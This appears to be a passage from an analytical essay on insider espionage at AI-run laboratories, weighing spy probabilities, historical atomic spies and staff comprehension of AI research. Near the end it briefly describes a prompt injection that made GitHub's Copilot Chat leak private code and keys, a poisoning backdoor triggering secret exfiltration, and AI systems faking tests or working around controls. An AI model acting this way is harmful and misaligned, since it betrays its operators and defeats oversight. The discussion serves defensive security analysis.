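| System administrators and security engineers | 20–200* | Seldom needed | High | High, unless files are in separate compartments |
| Engineers who trace difficult faults | 10–50* | Seldom needed | High | Part of the model's design |
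| Power company staff | Dozens* | Power lines and substations | None | Timing of training |
| Chip designers and factory workers | Tens of thousands, few on one customer's needs* | Chips before delivery | None, except through tampering | Sometimes a customer's plans |
| Research supervisors | 100–2,000 | Mainly offices | Varies | One narrow area, or much more |
| Directors and executives | Dozens | Mainly offices | Not needed | An outline, or more on request |

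Construction crews are the largest group on the site while it grows. Once they leave, the 300 to 1,000 permanent workers would far outnumber the 100 people with privileged access in Dean's forecast. Most of these workers would have physical access but little knowledge. The exceptions are administrators and engineers who trace faults, who are few and can reach the weights without entering the building. A laboratory that kept 2,000 research supervisors would still have more people on the research side, unless it used several sites of this size.

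## Whether a smaller staff means fewer spies

If every employee is equally likely to be a spy, a laboratory with 100 people who know its secrets should have a twentieth as many spies as one with 2,000. Its chance of having any spy at all falls more slowly. Suppose that each of n people has a chance r of being compromised, and that these chances are independent, so one person's betrayal makes nobody else's more or less likely. The chance that one person is loyal is 1 − r, and the chance that all n are loyal is (1 − r)^n. Therefore:

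chance of at least one spy = 1 − (1 − r)^n

The table uses three values of r. The lowest, about one in 600, is the rate of known spies at Los Alamos. The other two come from Dean's forecast, in which the rate starts at 0.5% and peaks at 1%.

| People with access | r = 0.16% | r = 0.5% | r = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 96% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 80% | 99% | Over 99.9% |
| 200 | 27% | 63% | 87% |
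| 100 | 15% | 39% | 63% |
| 20 | 3% | 10% | 18% |

If each employee has a 0.5% chance of being a spy, cutting the staff from 2,000 to 1,000 halves the expected number of spies from ten to five, but at least one is still almost certain. Further cuts reduce that chance much more. But Dean's standard for good security is a 95% chance of stopping an attacker, and at this rate only a staff of ten or fewer has a 95% chance of containing no spy. For a staff of 100 to have the same chance, each employee's chance of being a spy would have to be about one in 2,000.

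### Where the forecast's rates come from

Dean bases his 0.5% loosely on the Manhattan Project, where he thinks about five of the 1,000 most important employees were spies. Los Alamos had four known spies, but two of them, a machinist and an Army technician, may not have ranked among the top 1,000, so his figure seems to allow for spies at other sites or spies nobody caught.

Dean then raises the rate as governments take more interest in AI. At OpenBrain, 5 of the 1,000 people with privileged access are compromised in December 2024, and 20 of 2,000 in December 2026. By April 2027 the figure is 3 of 300. The number of people with access and the number compromised have both fallen by 85%, so the smaller staff accounts for the whole drop in compromised people. Tighter security starts to lower the rate in August, when 1 of 200 is compromised, and in December Dean expects no spies among the last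 100. DeepCent isolates its staff sooner and gets rid of its last American spy in May 2027.

If each of 100 people has a 0.5% chance of being a spy, the most likely number of spies is zero, but the probability of that is only 61%. A forecast that gives only a whole number of spies leaves out the 39% chance that there is at least one.

Dean supports his figure of one spy among 200 people with the smaller of his two polls of security specialists. The specialists gave a 51% chance that 200 top AI researchers on an American government project would include at least one foreign spy or coerced person, even if the government had chosen them to avoid this. For a Chinese project they gave 31.7%. By the formula, these answers imply rates of 0.36% and 0.19% per person. At 0.36%, a staff of 100 would still have a 30% chance of including a spy. But so few people answered that the poll adds little more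 than informed guesses.

### Known American spies

A much larger set of cases comes from the Defense Personnel and Security Research Center, which studies security for the US Department of Defense. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) uses the center's database to analyze 209 Americans who committed espionage or related offenses between 1947 and 2015. Most passed or tried to pass national secrets to a foreign government, though the total also includes some leakers and people who broke export laws. Herbig grouped them by when their offenses began.

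| | 1947–1979 | 1980–1989 | 1990–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known offenders | 68 | 74 | 67 |
| Main motive: money | 44% | 63% | 37% |
| Main motive: loyalty to another country or cause | 22% | 18% | 35% |
| Main motive: coercion | 7% | 0% | 0% |
| Volunteered | 51% | 64% | 59% |
| Caught before passing anything | 9% | 39% | 28% |
| Spied for five years or more | 37% | 26% | 18% |

Researchers inferred the motives from public sources, often from what the spies said after their arrest, so the percentages are approximate. The 1980s were unusual because many young, low-ranking servicemen tried to sell secrets and failed.

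The decline in long spying careers, which Herbig considers heartening, may be partly an illusion, because someone who began in 2005 and was still spying undetected in 2015 would not appear in the data. Marta Velazquez, a lawyer for several US government agencies, became a Cuban agent in 1983. The FBI learned about her in 2002, and the public only in 2013. Walter Kendall Myers, a State Department analyst, and his wife Gwendolyn spied for Cuba for three decades before their arrest in 2009.

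Publicly known cases understate the number of spies, because some spies are never found and governments keep other cases secret. The center had 173 cases when it published its previous report in 2008, and some of the 36 it has added since involve people who began spying much earlier.

Turning the cases into a rate requires an estimate of how many people had security clearances. At least 138 of the 209 had one when they began spying. If they spied for five years on average, about ten were active at any given time. If two million Americans held clearances, a figure used here only for illustration, the rate would be one in 200,000, or a thousandth of Dean's 0.5%.

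Undiscovered spies could hardly explain such a large gap. A better explanation is that most people with clearances know little that a foreign government would work hard to get. The staff of a leading AI laboratory would know a great deal, so Los Alamos is probably the closer comparison, even though its staff belonged to a generation unusually sympathetic to the Soviet Union.

Herbig's cases also cast doubt on the assumption that each person's chance of spying is independent of everyone else's. Of the 87 people who were recruited, friends or relatives brought in 30. Velazquez recruited Ana Montes, a fellow student who later became the Defense Intelligence Agency's top analyst on Cuba. If spies come in clusters, a laboratory is more likely than the formula suggests to have no spies, but also more likely to have several if it has any.

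### If the rival's effort stays the same

If an AI company dismisses 95% of its researchers, a rival's intelligence service can direct the same recruiters and money at those who remain. The chance that any one employee becomes a spy may therefore rise as the staff shrinks.

Suppose that a rival's efforts produce one recruit on average, whatever the size of the staff. Then each of the n employees has a chance r = 1/n of being recruited, and the chance of at least one spy is 63% for a staff of 200 and 64% for a staff of 20. If the same efforts produced only a tenth of a recruit on average, the chance would be about 10% for either staff size. The risk depends on how good the rival is at recruiting, and hardly at all on the number of employees.

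The most capable states in RAND's classification can spend up to $1 billion on one operation. That is $500,000 per person if the laboratory has 2,000 staff. If it has only 100, the figure rises to $10 million per person, enough to investigate everyone's debts, friends and family for years.

But only part of the risk comes from recruiters. In Herbig's data, foreign intelligence services recruited 57 of the 207 people for whom she could tell how they began, or 28%. The rest volunteered or joined through friends and relatives, and their number should fall roughly in line with the staff. Dean's original 5 spies among 1,000 people would divide into about 1.4 whom a foreign service recruited and 3.6 others. If the staff fell to 100 and the recruiters were as successful as before, the expected number would be:

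1.4 + 3.6 / 10 = 1.76

That gives an 83% chance of at least one spy, compared with 39% if r had stayed at 0.5%.

This assumes that recruiters can always find someone to recruit. Among 2,000 people they can look for the one with gambling debts or a grudge, while a staff of 20 may include nobody like that. If only 2% of people would ever give in, a staff of 20 would have a 67% chance of including none of them. If 10% would, the chance would be only 12%. Whether small staffs are safer therefore depends on what share of people a determined state could compromise. The known cases are little help in estimating that share, because most of those spies had thousands of colleagues whom a recruiter could have approached instead.

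### Easier to target, easier to protect

Once a rival knows the names of the 100 people who matter, it can tailor its approach to each one. It could threaten relatives within its reach, or send someone to befriend a lonely researcher. Coercion was the main motive of only 5 of Herbig's 209 offenders, which is some reassurance. But threats become more attractive when an intelligence service has few alternatives and a lot to gain.

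The company can also investigate 100 people far more thoroughly than 2,000, and check what they report about themselves. Benjamin Bishop, a contractor at the US military's Pacific headquarters, had to disclose his contacts with foreigners. When he began an affair with a Chinese graduate student, to whom he later gave secrets, he listed her under a man's version of her name. An investigator with only 100 files might well have checked who the contact was.

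High pay would protect against ordinary bribes. Of the 50 offenders since 1990 whose payments are known, 34 received nothing and none received $1 million. A researcher who earns several million dollars a year has little reason to risk prison for such sums, although a state offering $10 million might still tempt some. High pay would be less effective against people motivated by loyalty to another country or cause, and after 1990 such loyalty was the main motive almost as often as money was.

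Dean expects the rival's greater effort and the company's tighter security to cancel out for much of 2027, so he keeps his rate roughly constant. That is a reasonable guess, but neither the Los Alamos case nor Herbig's data can confirm it.

When a company shrinks, some of the people it keeps may already be spies. If 20 of OpenBrain's 2,000 people were spies and it kept 100 people at random, it would have a 64% chance of keeping at least one spy. Careful vetting would lower this figure, but spies will try to stay. Cuban intelligence told Kendall Myers to look for a job with access to secrets, and he eventually got one at the State Department. A rival could likewise tell its agents to make themselves indispensable before the cuts.

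Some of the 1,900 people who would lose their access would resent it. Jeffrey Charlton, an engineer at Lockheed, was unhappy with the terms of his early retirement in 1989 and left with classified documents on Navy stealth and anti-submarine programs. He later tried to sell them to undercover FBI agents for $100,000. Ten of the offenders Herbig studied had no clearance when they began spying and relied on what they remembered. What former staff remember could still be valuable in the first months after a large cut.

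### How secrets leak over time

All these figures describe a single moment. A small staff might also leak if it has to keep a secret for many years. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, modeled this problem to show that a faked moon landing, for example, would have involved too many people to stay secret. Each of N people has a chance p of exposing the secret in a year, deliberately or by accident. For a group of constant size:

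yearly leak rate = 1 − (1 − p)^N

chance of exposure within t years = 1 − e^(−t × yearly leak rate)

The first line has the same form as the formula for at least one spy, but uses a yearly chance of leaking.

Grimes estimated p from three scandals that insiders exposed: the National Security Agency's internet surveillance, which he took to involve 30,000 people over 6 years; the Tuskegee experiment, in which American health officials withheld treatment from men with syphilis (6,700 people, 25 years); and unreliable forensic work at the FBI (500 people, 6 years). He assumed that each secret had at least an even chance of coming out by the time it did. His estimates of p ranged from about 4 in a million per year to 60 times that. At the lowest rate, a secret kept by about 1,250 people for ten years, or by 125 people for a century, would have a 5% chance of exposure.

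Applied to a laboratory, the highest rate gives 2,000 people a 32% chance of a leak within a year and 100 people a 2.4% chance. At the lowest rate, the chances are 0.8% and 0.04%. Smaller is much safer in this model, but there are several reasons not to rely on the numbers:

- Grimes counted the agency's entire staff, though most of them probably knew nothing about the program. He did this deliberately to favor the conspirators, but it makes p too low.
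- He used only conspiracies that came to light, which may make p too high, as he acknowledges.
- In the original equation, the chance that a secret had already come out could fall as the conspirators died, which is impossible. Skepchick's *No, Scientists Didn’t Disprove Conspiracy Theories with Math* repeats the writer Martin Robbins's complaint that a basic error threw off the whole model. Grimes's *Correction* (2016) fixed the equation for groups that change in size and maintained that his conclusions, which assumed a constant size, still held.
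- The results for very large groups depend on the unit of time. The yearly leak rate cannot exceed 1, so no group, however large, has more than a 63% chance of exposure in its first year. In 2016, drug companies with 714,000 employees took more than three years to reach a 95% chance. When Grimes measured time in weeks in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (2021), drug companies with about 887,000 reached it in 45 weeks. This hardly affects groups of a few hundred.

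The biggest problem with applying his scandals to a laboratory is that his leakers told the public about wrongdoing. A spy tells one foreign government, which has strong reasons to keep quiet. The spy may also have no moral objection to the work. The scandals are therefore poor evidence of how often employees pass on trade secrets.

Grimes also considered a variant of the model that is more useful here, in which a conspiracy gets rid of members and the resulting panic makes each remaining person more likely to talk. If p doubles every time N halves, the two effects cancel and the yearly leak rate barely changes. A fixed recruiting effort produces the same result for a different reason. A company that dismissed most of its researchers could face both problems at once.

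### How much each spy could take

Fewer spies can still do as much damage if each has access to more information. Montes passed information to Cuba for 17 years, and Pistillo and colleagues note that her access included the identities of covert American agents. They also cite Terry Childs, a network engineer who had administrative access to San Francisco's municipal computer network and locked the city out of parts of it.

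Suppose that each person sees a random share s of the laboratory's secrets, and that a spy passes on everything they see. The chance that any particular secret leaks is then 1 − (1 − r × s)^n. With r at Dean's peak of 1%:

| Staff and access | Chance that a given secret leaks |
|---|---|
| 1,000 people, each seeing a tenth | 63% |
| 100 people, each seeing everything | 63% |
| 100 people, each seeing a tenth | 10% |

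Cutting the staff by 90% doesn't reduce the average loss of secrets if everyone who stays sees ten times as much, but it makes the outcome more extreme. With 1,000 people, a rival would probably have about ten spies and collect roughly 63% of the secrets. With 100 people who see everything, the rival would have a 37% chance of getting none of the secrets and a 63% chance of getting all of them.

A small staff would make it harder to keep each person's share at a tenth, because 100 people directing all the research would each have to cover more of it. They could leave more of the work to AI systems, but Pistillo and colleagues also count AI systems with authorized access as insiders.

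## Whether the remaining staff could understand and pass on the research

Klaus Fuchs could describe the implosion bomb to the Soviet Union because he had helped design it. In an AI-run laboratory, AI systems would do the designing. According to one argument, the remaining staff could not leak the research because the AI systems would produce more of it than anyone reads, in forms that people find hard to follow.

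### Code that nobody reads

When a programmer changes a shared program, a colleague normally reads the change before it takes effect. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 196,212 such changes by 802 developers at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told its engineers to double their output within a year by using AI. They reached the target in the tenth month, when the company was labeling about 90% of changes as AI-written.

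Human review did not keep up. The share of changes that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Because the company was making 3.1 times as many changes, people still reviewed more of them in total, but the number that no colleague reviewed grew about ninefold:

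3.1 × 0.32 / 0.11 = 9.0

The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, so the company had little reason to return to human review. However, a developer who asked an AI system for a change may understand it well even if no colleague reads it. This was also an ordinary software company, not an AI laboratory.

Some companies have gone further. StrongDM tells its AI agents that code "must not be reviewed by humans", according to *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026).

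Staff at the leading AI companies describe a similar change. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) quotes Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, who wrote that he barely looks at raw code anymore. Another OpenAI researcher, who posts as roon, thought people were still reading the code one or one and a half model generations earlier. Now they ask another copy of the model to read it. An Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore." These are individual remarks, and people who post about their work may exaggerate.

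Anthropic's own measure of automation doesn't test understanding either. Bodkin and colleagues point out that a person can supervise and approve work that Claude "leads" without understanding it.

Two experiments suggest that people learn less when they use AI. In a randomized trial by Shen and Tamkin, developers who used AI while learning a new programming library understood its concepts less well and were worse at reading and debugging code. On average, they did not save significant time. Kosmyna and colleagues found that people who relied on language models to write essays remembered less of what they had written, which would matter to a spy who had to report from memory. But neither experiment tested experts directing AI in a field they already knew, and such experts would probably lose less.

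### 722 mathematics manuscripts

Mathematics is a better test of whether experts can follow AI research when they try. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, which had worked on about 4,000 problems. An average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. But International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* notes that experts typically need months or even years to review a major result. Even at two weeks each, one mathematician would need about 28 years to check all 722 manuscripts.

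A computer can do part of the checking if someone translates a proof into Lean, a language in which software can verify each step. About 42% of the main results had a Lean version by late November, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of publishing them. The company did so because of a sign error in a proof, and it revised another 14 manuscripts, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable.

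A proof can pass a computer's check before people understand it. In September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, along with a version in Lean, a language that lets computers check proofs. A team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge later showed that the Lean code did not match the written paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the code contains a different solution from the paper's. OpenAI says its models may have found two proofs.

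Readers disagree about how clear the 722 manuscripts are. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the paper on one of his favorite problems and found it unintelligible. Infobae reports that Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University dismissed some of the texts as AI garbage, while Hector Pasten, a mathematician in Chile, thought that those he had looked at cited other researchers better. Several mathematicians also suspected that the model, rather than anyone at OpenAI, had thought of some of the questions, in which case some of the research may have had no human author even at the start. OpenAI did not respond when Scientific American asked about this.

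But experts can understand an AI's proof if they put in the effort. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a long-standing conjecture about how many pairs in a set of points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Outside mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a companion paper explaining it, according to OpenAI's *model disproves discrete geometry conjecture*. They had one proof to study instead of 722, so the confusion in October may have been due more to a lack of time than to a limit on what people can understand.

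The staff of an AI-run laboratory would have the same shortage of time, but a spy would not have to follow all of its research. Someone who understood very little of it could spend a week studying the one training method that a rival most wanted. Training methods are also easier to test than proofs, because a rival can try one on a small model even if nobody can explain why it works.

### Copying and explaining

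An insider can leak secrets by copying model weights, copying text, or explaining something from memory. Only explaining requires much understanding, although understanding also helps an insider choose which text to copy.

Copying the weights requires access to a very large file, which Dean assumes is about 2 terabytes, and a way to move it. Sending that much data over a month takes a steady 6 megabits a second, roughly as much as one high-definition video stream. An administrator would not need to know how the model worked to copy the weights, but would have to hide the transfer for weeks or carry out a storage drive.

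Text is far smaller than the weights. The 1 kilobyte in Dean's security standard is about 165 words, which takes just over a minute to read aloud. The weights are two billion times larger than that, not a million times as he says. They are a million times larger than a 2-megabyte secret, such as a program with 50,000 lines of 40 characters each. Even a complete training program might therefore be a million times smaller than the model it produced, and would fit easily on a phone.

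A person can copy information they don't understand by photographing a screen, printing a page or writing down a few numbers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite experiments from 2016 in which security testers looked around the offices of 46 companies for sensitive information. They obtained it in 91% of attempts, and about half of the attempts took less than 15 minutes. At Los Alamos, the machinist David Greenglass could sketch parts of the bomb without a physicist's understanding of it.

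An employee who explains the research from memory leaves no file to trace and carries nothing that a bag search would find. In 2025, Dean thought that around 1,000 employees of the leading American company could probably reproduce its secrets this way. This kind of leak should decline most if AI systems take over the research.

### Which insights a non-expert could carry

RAND's researchers describe algorithmic insights by six properties. The first four in the table affect how hard an insight is to protect, and the last two mainly affect its value to a rival. Some of the examples are RAND's, and others follow from its definitions.

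| Property | More useful to a spy who is not an expert | Less useful |
|---|---|---|
| Size | A tuning trick that fits in a few sentences | A training system with tens of thousands of lines of code, unless the spy can copy the files |
| Access | A method that many engineers and IT staff need for their work | A method that only a small team may see |
| Medium | A document, a slide or a screen | Skill that exists only in experts' heads |
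| Observability | A training trick that outsiders cannot detect | An idea that rivals can work out from the product |
| Transferability | A method that works on many kinds of model | A method that depends on one laboratory's chips and software |
| Shelf life | A method that stays valuable for years | A method that becomes outdated within weeks |

An important insight can be small and simple. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between an insight's value and how easy it is to protect. Their example is the attention mechanism, which lets a model identify which parts of a text are relevant to each other. It is part of the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Participants in RAND's workshop said that an idea like this could leak through an overheard phone call or a casual conversation at a party.

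A non-expert may be unable to repeat even a short explanation meant for an expert. An electrician who overheard two researchers discussing attention would probably remember only a few odd phrases. But a person can memorize 165 words without understanding them, and the recipient's engineers could try several versions if one detail was wrong. They could also ask their own AI systems to fill in the gaps, so the spy would need to understand less as those systems improved.

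Some valuable information needs hardly any explanation. A manager might know that the laboratory had spent three months on a promising method and abandoned it, or that it had just moved half of its chips to a different method. Fuchs probably spared the Soviets a false start by telling them about the problem with the first plutonium design, and a list of failed experiments could do the same for an AI company.

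A non-expert would have more trouble knowing what to take. An AI-run laboratory might produce millions of pages of code, results and discussion in a month, with the ten most valuable kilobytes scattered among them. A research lead might know exactly where to look, but an administrator might have to copy thousands of files and hope they included the right ones, and such a large transfer would be much easier to notice.

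### Asking the laboratory's own AI

The strongest reply to the argument is that an insider could ask the laboratory's AI to interpret the research. The AI could find the month's most important improvements, summarize them in a page and explain any step the insider didn't follow. An administrator who had never trained a model could ask what a rival's engineers would need to know to use each method.

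The laboratory would struggle to do without such a tool, because people who no longer read the code need explanations to supervise the research. It would depend on these explanations more as the research became harder to follow. An executive deciding whether to expand a project would want a clear account of what it had achieved and why it worked, and much of that account would also be useful to a rival.

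An assistant that can search all of a company's code has wider access than any one employee, which is why Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that such tools can reveal one compartment's material to people in another. This can happen without anyone intending it, as when a programmer asks for help with slow code and receives a technique that another team had kept secret.

Attackers can also exploit such tools. In 2025 researchers showed that an attacker could hide instructions in material that GitHub's Copilot Chat, a coding assistant, would read, and use them to extract source code and access keys from other people's private files. RAND's researchers describe a more elaborate attack, in which someone corrupts a model's training data so that the model later copies secrets to a less protected place when it encounters a particular phrase or date. Security specialists at AI companies have raised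 this concern, but the RAND study gives no example of anyone stealing insights this way.

The laboratory could respond by making the assistant refuse such requests and by recording them. RAND's lists of controls include several that would help:

- At level 2, the company limits which algorithmic insights it uses as training data.
- At level 3, its computer systems enforce the boundaries between compartments and monitor information that crosses them.
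- At level 4, the operating system prevents even privileged users in one compartment from reading another's files, and staff may not use AI coding assistants that run on outside computers.

With these controls, an assistant could search only the files that its user could already open. If an administrator requested the month's best training methods, the request would fail, and a security officer could ask the administrator why they had made it. Limits on training data matter because an assistant that had learned a secret method during training could describe it without opening any file.

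If people at an AI-run laboratory learned about the research mainly by asking an AI system, the company would have a list of who had asked about each secret, and investigators could start with a handful of names after a leak. Los Alamos lacked this advantage, because a scientist there could learn about a colleague's work over lunch and leave no record.

Refusing to answer questions would not stop people whose jobs entitle them to the answers. A research lead has good reason to ask how a new training method works, and her question would look the same if she planned to pass the answer to a rival. She could read the explanation on an approved screen, remember the important parts and write them down at home. The laboratory could make the answers vaguer, but then she might approve an experiment she should have stopped. So the controls would help most against administrators and staff in other compartments,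 and least against the people who direct the research.

### Who would still need to understand, and how to test it

Research leads have to understand the methods they choose between, and safety reviewers would need to understand both an AI system's results and how it reached them. Bodkin and colleagues warn that people who don't follow the work are less likely to notice that a system has faked a test, left a task unfinished or worked around a control. A reviewer who reads only the system's own summary may miss all three.

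A proposed oral examination, called a comprehension audit, would test whether any of the remaining staff understand the research. Independent auditors choose a piece of research, such as a change to a training method, and study it without telling the team. They then call the team, at short notice, to a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes. The team has to explain what the work does, why they designed it that way and how it can fail. Team members may use AI to find and display material, but not to analyze it or answer for them.

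For each important part of the design, the code and the research process, at least one person must show a thorough understanding. The standard for the results and their analysis is slightly lower. Nobody has to explain why the trained model behaves as it does beyond what the industry generally understands. If the team fails, the company must pause any release that depends on the work until the team fixes the problem.

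A modest number of audits could reveal a widespread loss of understanding. If teams would fail an audit on 25% of projects, auditing 17 projects at random gives a 99% chance of finding at least one failure, by the same formula used for the chance of at least one spy. If the failure rate were 5%, auditors would need to check 90 projects for the same chance. As far as Bodkin and colleagues know, no published system of checks on frontier AI companies yet requires this kind of evidence.

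The audit is meant for safety, but it also measures how much staff could leak from memory. A person who can explain a training method to an expert without help from AI can also explain it to a rival's engineers. Concern for secrecy might therefore lead a company to prefer that its staff fail, even if it wants them to pass for safety. Dividing knowledge among the staff would ease this conflict, because the audit allows a team to pool what its members know. Five people who each understood a fifth of a method could pass together, and a spy among them could leak only their own fifth from memory. But the auditors need about as much training in the company's private methods as new technical staff, and Bodkin and colleagues recommend replacing auditors from time to time, which would add another person who knew the secrets each time.

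A laboratory could adapt the test to measure leaks directly. It could ask a research lead, a manager and an administrator to describe the same new method from memory to engineers who had never seen it. The engineers would then try to reproduce the improvement on a small model, with help from their own AI systems. The laboratory could repeat the test with different staff after giving each an hour with its internal assistant. If administrators then did nearly as well as research leads, isolating the leads would do little to prevent leaks unless the laboratory also restricted the assistant.

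## Machinists, technicians and facilities staff as espionage targets

At least three of the Soviet Union's sources in the Manhattan Project were Army technicians. David Greenglass worked in a machine shop, George Koval measured radiation and Oscar Seborer worked on electrical circuits. None had the scientific standing of Klaus Fuchs, so they are a better guide than he is to what a repair technician or an administrator at an AI-run laboratory might give a rival.

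### David Greenglass and the lens molds

Greenglass had dropped out of engineering school and become a machinist. When the Army sent him to Los Alamos in the summer of 1944, he did not know what he was working on. His wife, Ruth, told him, having learned it from his brother-in-law, Julius Rosenberg, who ran a Soviet spy ring in New York and recruited Greenglass through her. Haynes told the Nuclear Museum that it was sheer luck for the Soviets that the Army posted him there.

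Greenglass's shop made molds for high-explosive lenses. Each lens combined explosives that detonate at different speeds, in a shape that made the shock wave converge on a central point, much as a glass lens focuses light. The implosion bomb needed these lenses to squeeze its plutonium evenly. Greenglass gave the Soviets sketches of the molds, a diagram of the bomb with written explanations, a list of scientists at Los Alamos, and a list of people there who might agree to spy. According to *Soviet Atomic Espionage* (1951), a study by the US Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, he learned far more than his job required. The Soviets paid him $850 and gave him another $5,000 in 1950 to flee the country.

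The value of the sketches became an issue at the Rosenbergs' trial in 1951. Walter Koski, a chemist who had worked on the lenses at Los Alamos, testified that the sketches were rough and left out the relative dimensions, which mattered. But nobody had published anything on the subject, and Koski thought an expert could grasp the principle from the sketches and Greenglass's descriptions, according to the transcript published by Famous Trials. Outside physicists could not judge the diagram of the whole bomb, because the defense asked the court to seal it. Two lawyers obtained its release in 1966, according to the American National Archives' *Cross-section Sketch of Atomic Bomb* (1951).

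The Soviets seem to have lost interest in Greenglass. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy describes a meeting in New York at which a Soviet official asked him for a mathematical formula concerning the lenses, which he could not supply. The courier Harry Gold once collected papers from both Fuchs and Greenglass on one trip. When his Soviet superior ordered him to go back to Fuchs, Gold offered to visit Greenglass again too, but the superior said it was not worthwhile. After the war, someone suggested that Greenglass study science so that he could be a more useful agent.

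The committee judged David Greenglass the least effective of the four people it listed as betrayers of atomic secrets, but allowed that he might have passed on practical know-how about the molds, knowledge that Fuchs, a theorist, did not have. A rival that already has a theorist's account may still want to know how a workshop makes the parts.

The FBI found Greenglass in 1950 through Gold, the courier he shared with Fuchs. Haynes considers the KGB's use of one courier for both men a terrible mistake. Greenglass received a 15-year prison sentence, according to the 1967 ruling in *Sobell v. United States*.

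### George Koval's freedom of movement

George Koval was a trained Soviet intelligence officer with a technician's job. He grew up in Iowa, moved to the Soviet Union with his family in 1932 and took a degree in chemical technology in Moscow. The GRU, Soviet military intelligence, sent him back to the United States in 1940. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *George Koval*, he used his own name but told people he was an orphan from New York. His superiors wanted him to find out about chemical weapons. Then the Army drafted him, noticed his technical ability and, in August 1944, sent him to Oak Ridge, where the Manhattan Project enriched uranium.

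There he became a health physics officer and measured radiation throughout the site to protect the workers. The job gave him top-secret clearance and a reason to enter almost any building. In June 1945 the Army moved him to a secret laboratory in Dayton, Ohio, where he did the same work and could again go where he liked. Dayton produced the initiator, a small polonium device at the bomb's center that started the chain reaction.

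Koval told the GRU how much polonium Oak Ridge was producing and that it was going to Los Alamos. The historian David Holloway thinks this helped the Soviets work out how the two sites were connected. In February 1946 the GRU received a report from Koval that briefly described how to make polonium, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History.

Russian officials have claimed much more. When President Putin posthumously honored Koval in 2007, the Defense Ministry's newspaper wrote that the initiator of the first Soviet bomb followed a "recipe" from Koval. But a brief description may not amount to a recipe, and the ministry was celebrating one of its own agents. Haynes warns that very little has come out of the GRU's archives and that parts of Koval's story may be unreliable.

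Koval left the Army in 1946 and sailed for Europe in 1948, but the FBI did not open its investigation until the mid-1950s. He had studied chemistry for years, so he could recognize what was important on his rounds, and someone like Greenglass would have learned less from them. An AI-run laboratory might likewise hire a cooling technician without knowing that he had once trained AI models.

### Oscar Seborer's limited view

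Seborer had studied electrical engineering before the Army sent him to Los Alamos in December 1944. His group developed the circuit that fired all the implosion bomb's detonators at the same moment. He also helped prepare measurements for Trinity, the first test of an atomic bomb. Two groups competed for his time.

Evidence of Seborer's spying stayed hidden in FBI files for more than 60 years. Klehr and Haynes (2019), in *Project SOLO and the Seborers*, pieced the story together from a few dozen pages scattered among tens of thousands. In 1955 Isidore Needleman, a communist lawyer who had been Seborer's link to the Soviets, showed a friend a note saying that Seborer had given them "the formula for the 'A' bomb". Needleman burned the note, but the friend was an FBI informant. By then Seborer was living in Moscow, having left the United States in 1951.

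Alan Carr, a historian at Los Alamos, disagreed with the New York Times's suggestion in January 2020 that Seborer had probably known more than the other three spies at the laboratory. In *The Story of Oscar Seborer, Atomic Spy* (2020), Carr wrote that Seborer "only had a limited view of the overall project" and that Fuchs knew far more. Seborer would have understood the firing circuit, some measuring techniques and perhaps how to assemble the bomb. He would have known nothing about producing plutonium or enriching uranium, and little about the physics of the weapon. In a longer paper, *Oscar Seborer* (2020), Carr judged Seborer's information to be roughly as valuable as Greenglass's.

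Carr found no record of what Seborer took, so he had to infer it from the jobs Seborer held and from the rule that technicians could have only the information their tasks required. That rule may be a poor guide, since Greenglass got around it and the laboratory let staff leave safes open as long as an authorized person was watching them. Still, Carr's judgment fits the evidence better than Needleman's note does, because no single formula would have been enough for anyone to build the bomb.

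Greenglass and Seborer worked in the same division. Greenglass knew about the shape of the explosives and Seborer knew about the circuit that set them off, so together they could tell the Soviets more about the bomb than either could alone. A rival that recruited several technicians from one laboratory could also combine what they knew.

### Later cases: a subcontractor, a reactor technician and an administrator

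Abdul Qadeer Khan, who later led Pakistan's uranium enrichment program, learned about centrifuges at FDO, a Dutch subcontractor. A centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning it as a gas at very high speed. Khan had no clearance to visit the enrichment plant in Almelo, but according to the Carnegie Endowment (2005), he went many times with his employers' consent. In September 1974 he wrote to Pakistan's prime minister to offer his services. Late that year, the plant gave him advanced German centrifuge designs to translate into Dutch and left him alone with them for 16 days.

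Dutch intelligence had begun to monitor Khan soon after he joined FDO, because he was asking technical questions unrelated to his own projects. The government later investigated how much he could have learned. It found that he could have gathered everything FDO knew about centrifuges, but this finding was secret until a Dutch radio program made it public (reproduced in Kernenergie in Nederland, 2005). The government's published version was more cautious. Kernenergie in Nederland's *Kamer krijgt zeer gekuiste versie van Khan-rapport* reports that the investigators could not prove beyond doubt that he had deliberately taken secrets or passed them on, but thought it plausible that Pakistan had obtained the technology through him.

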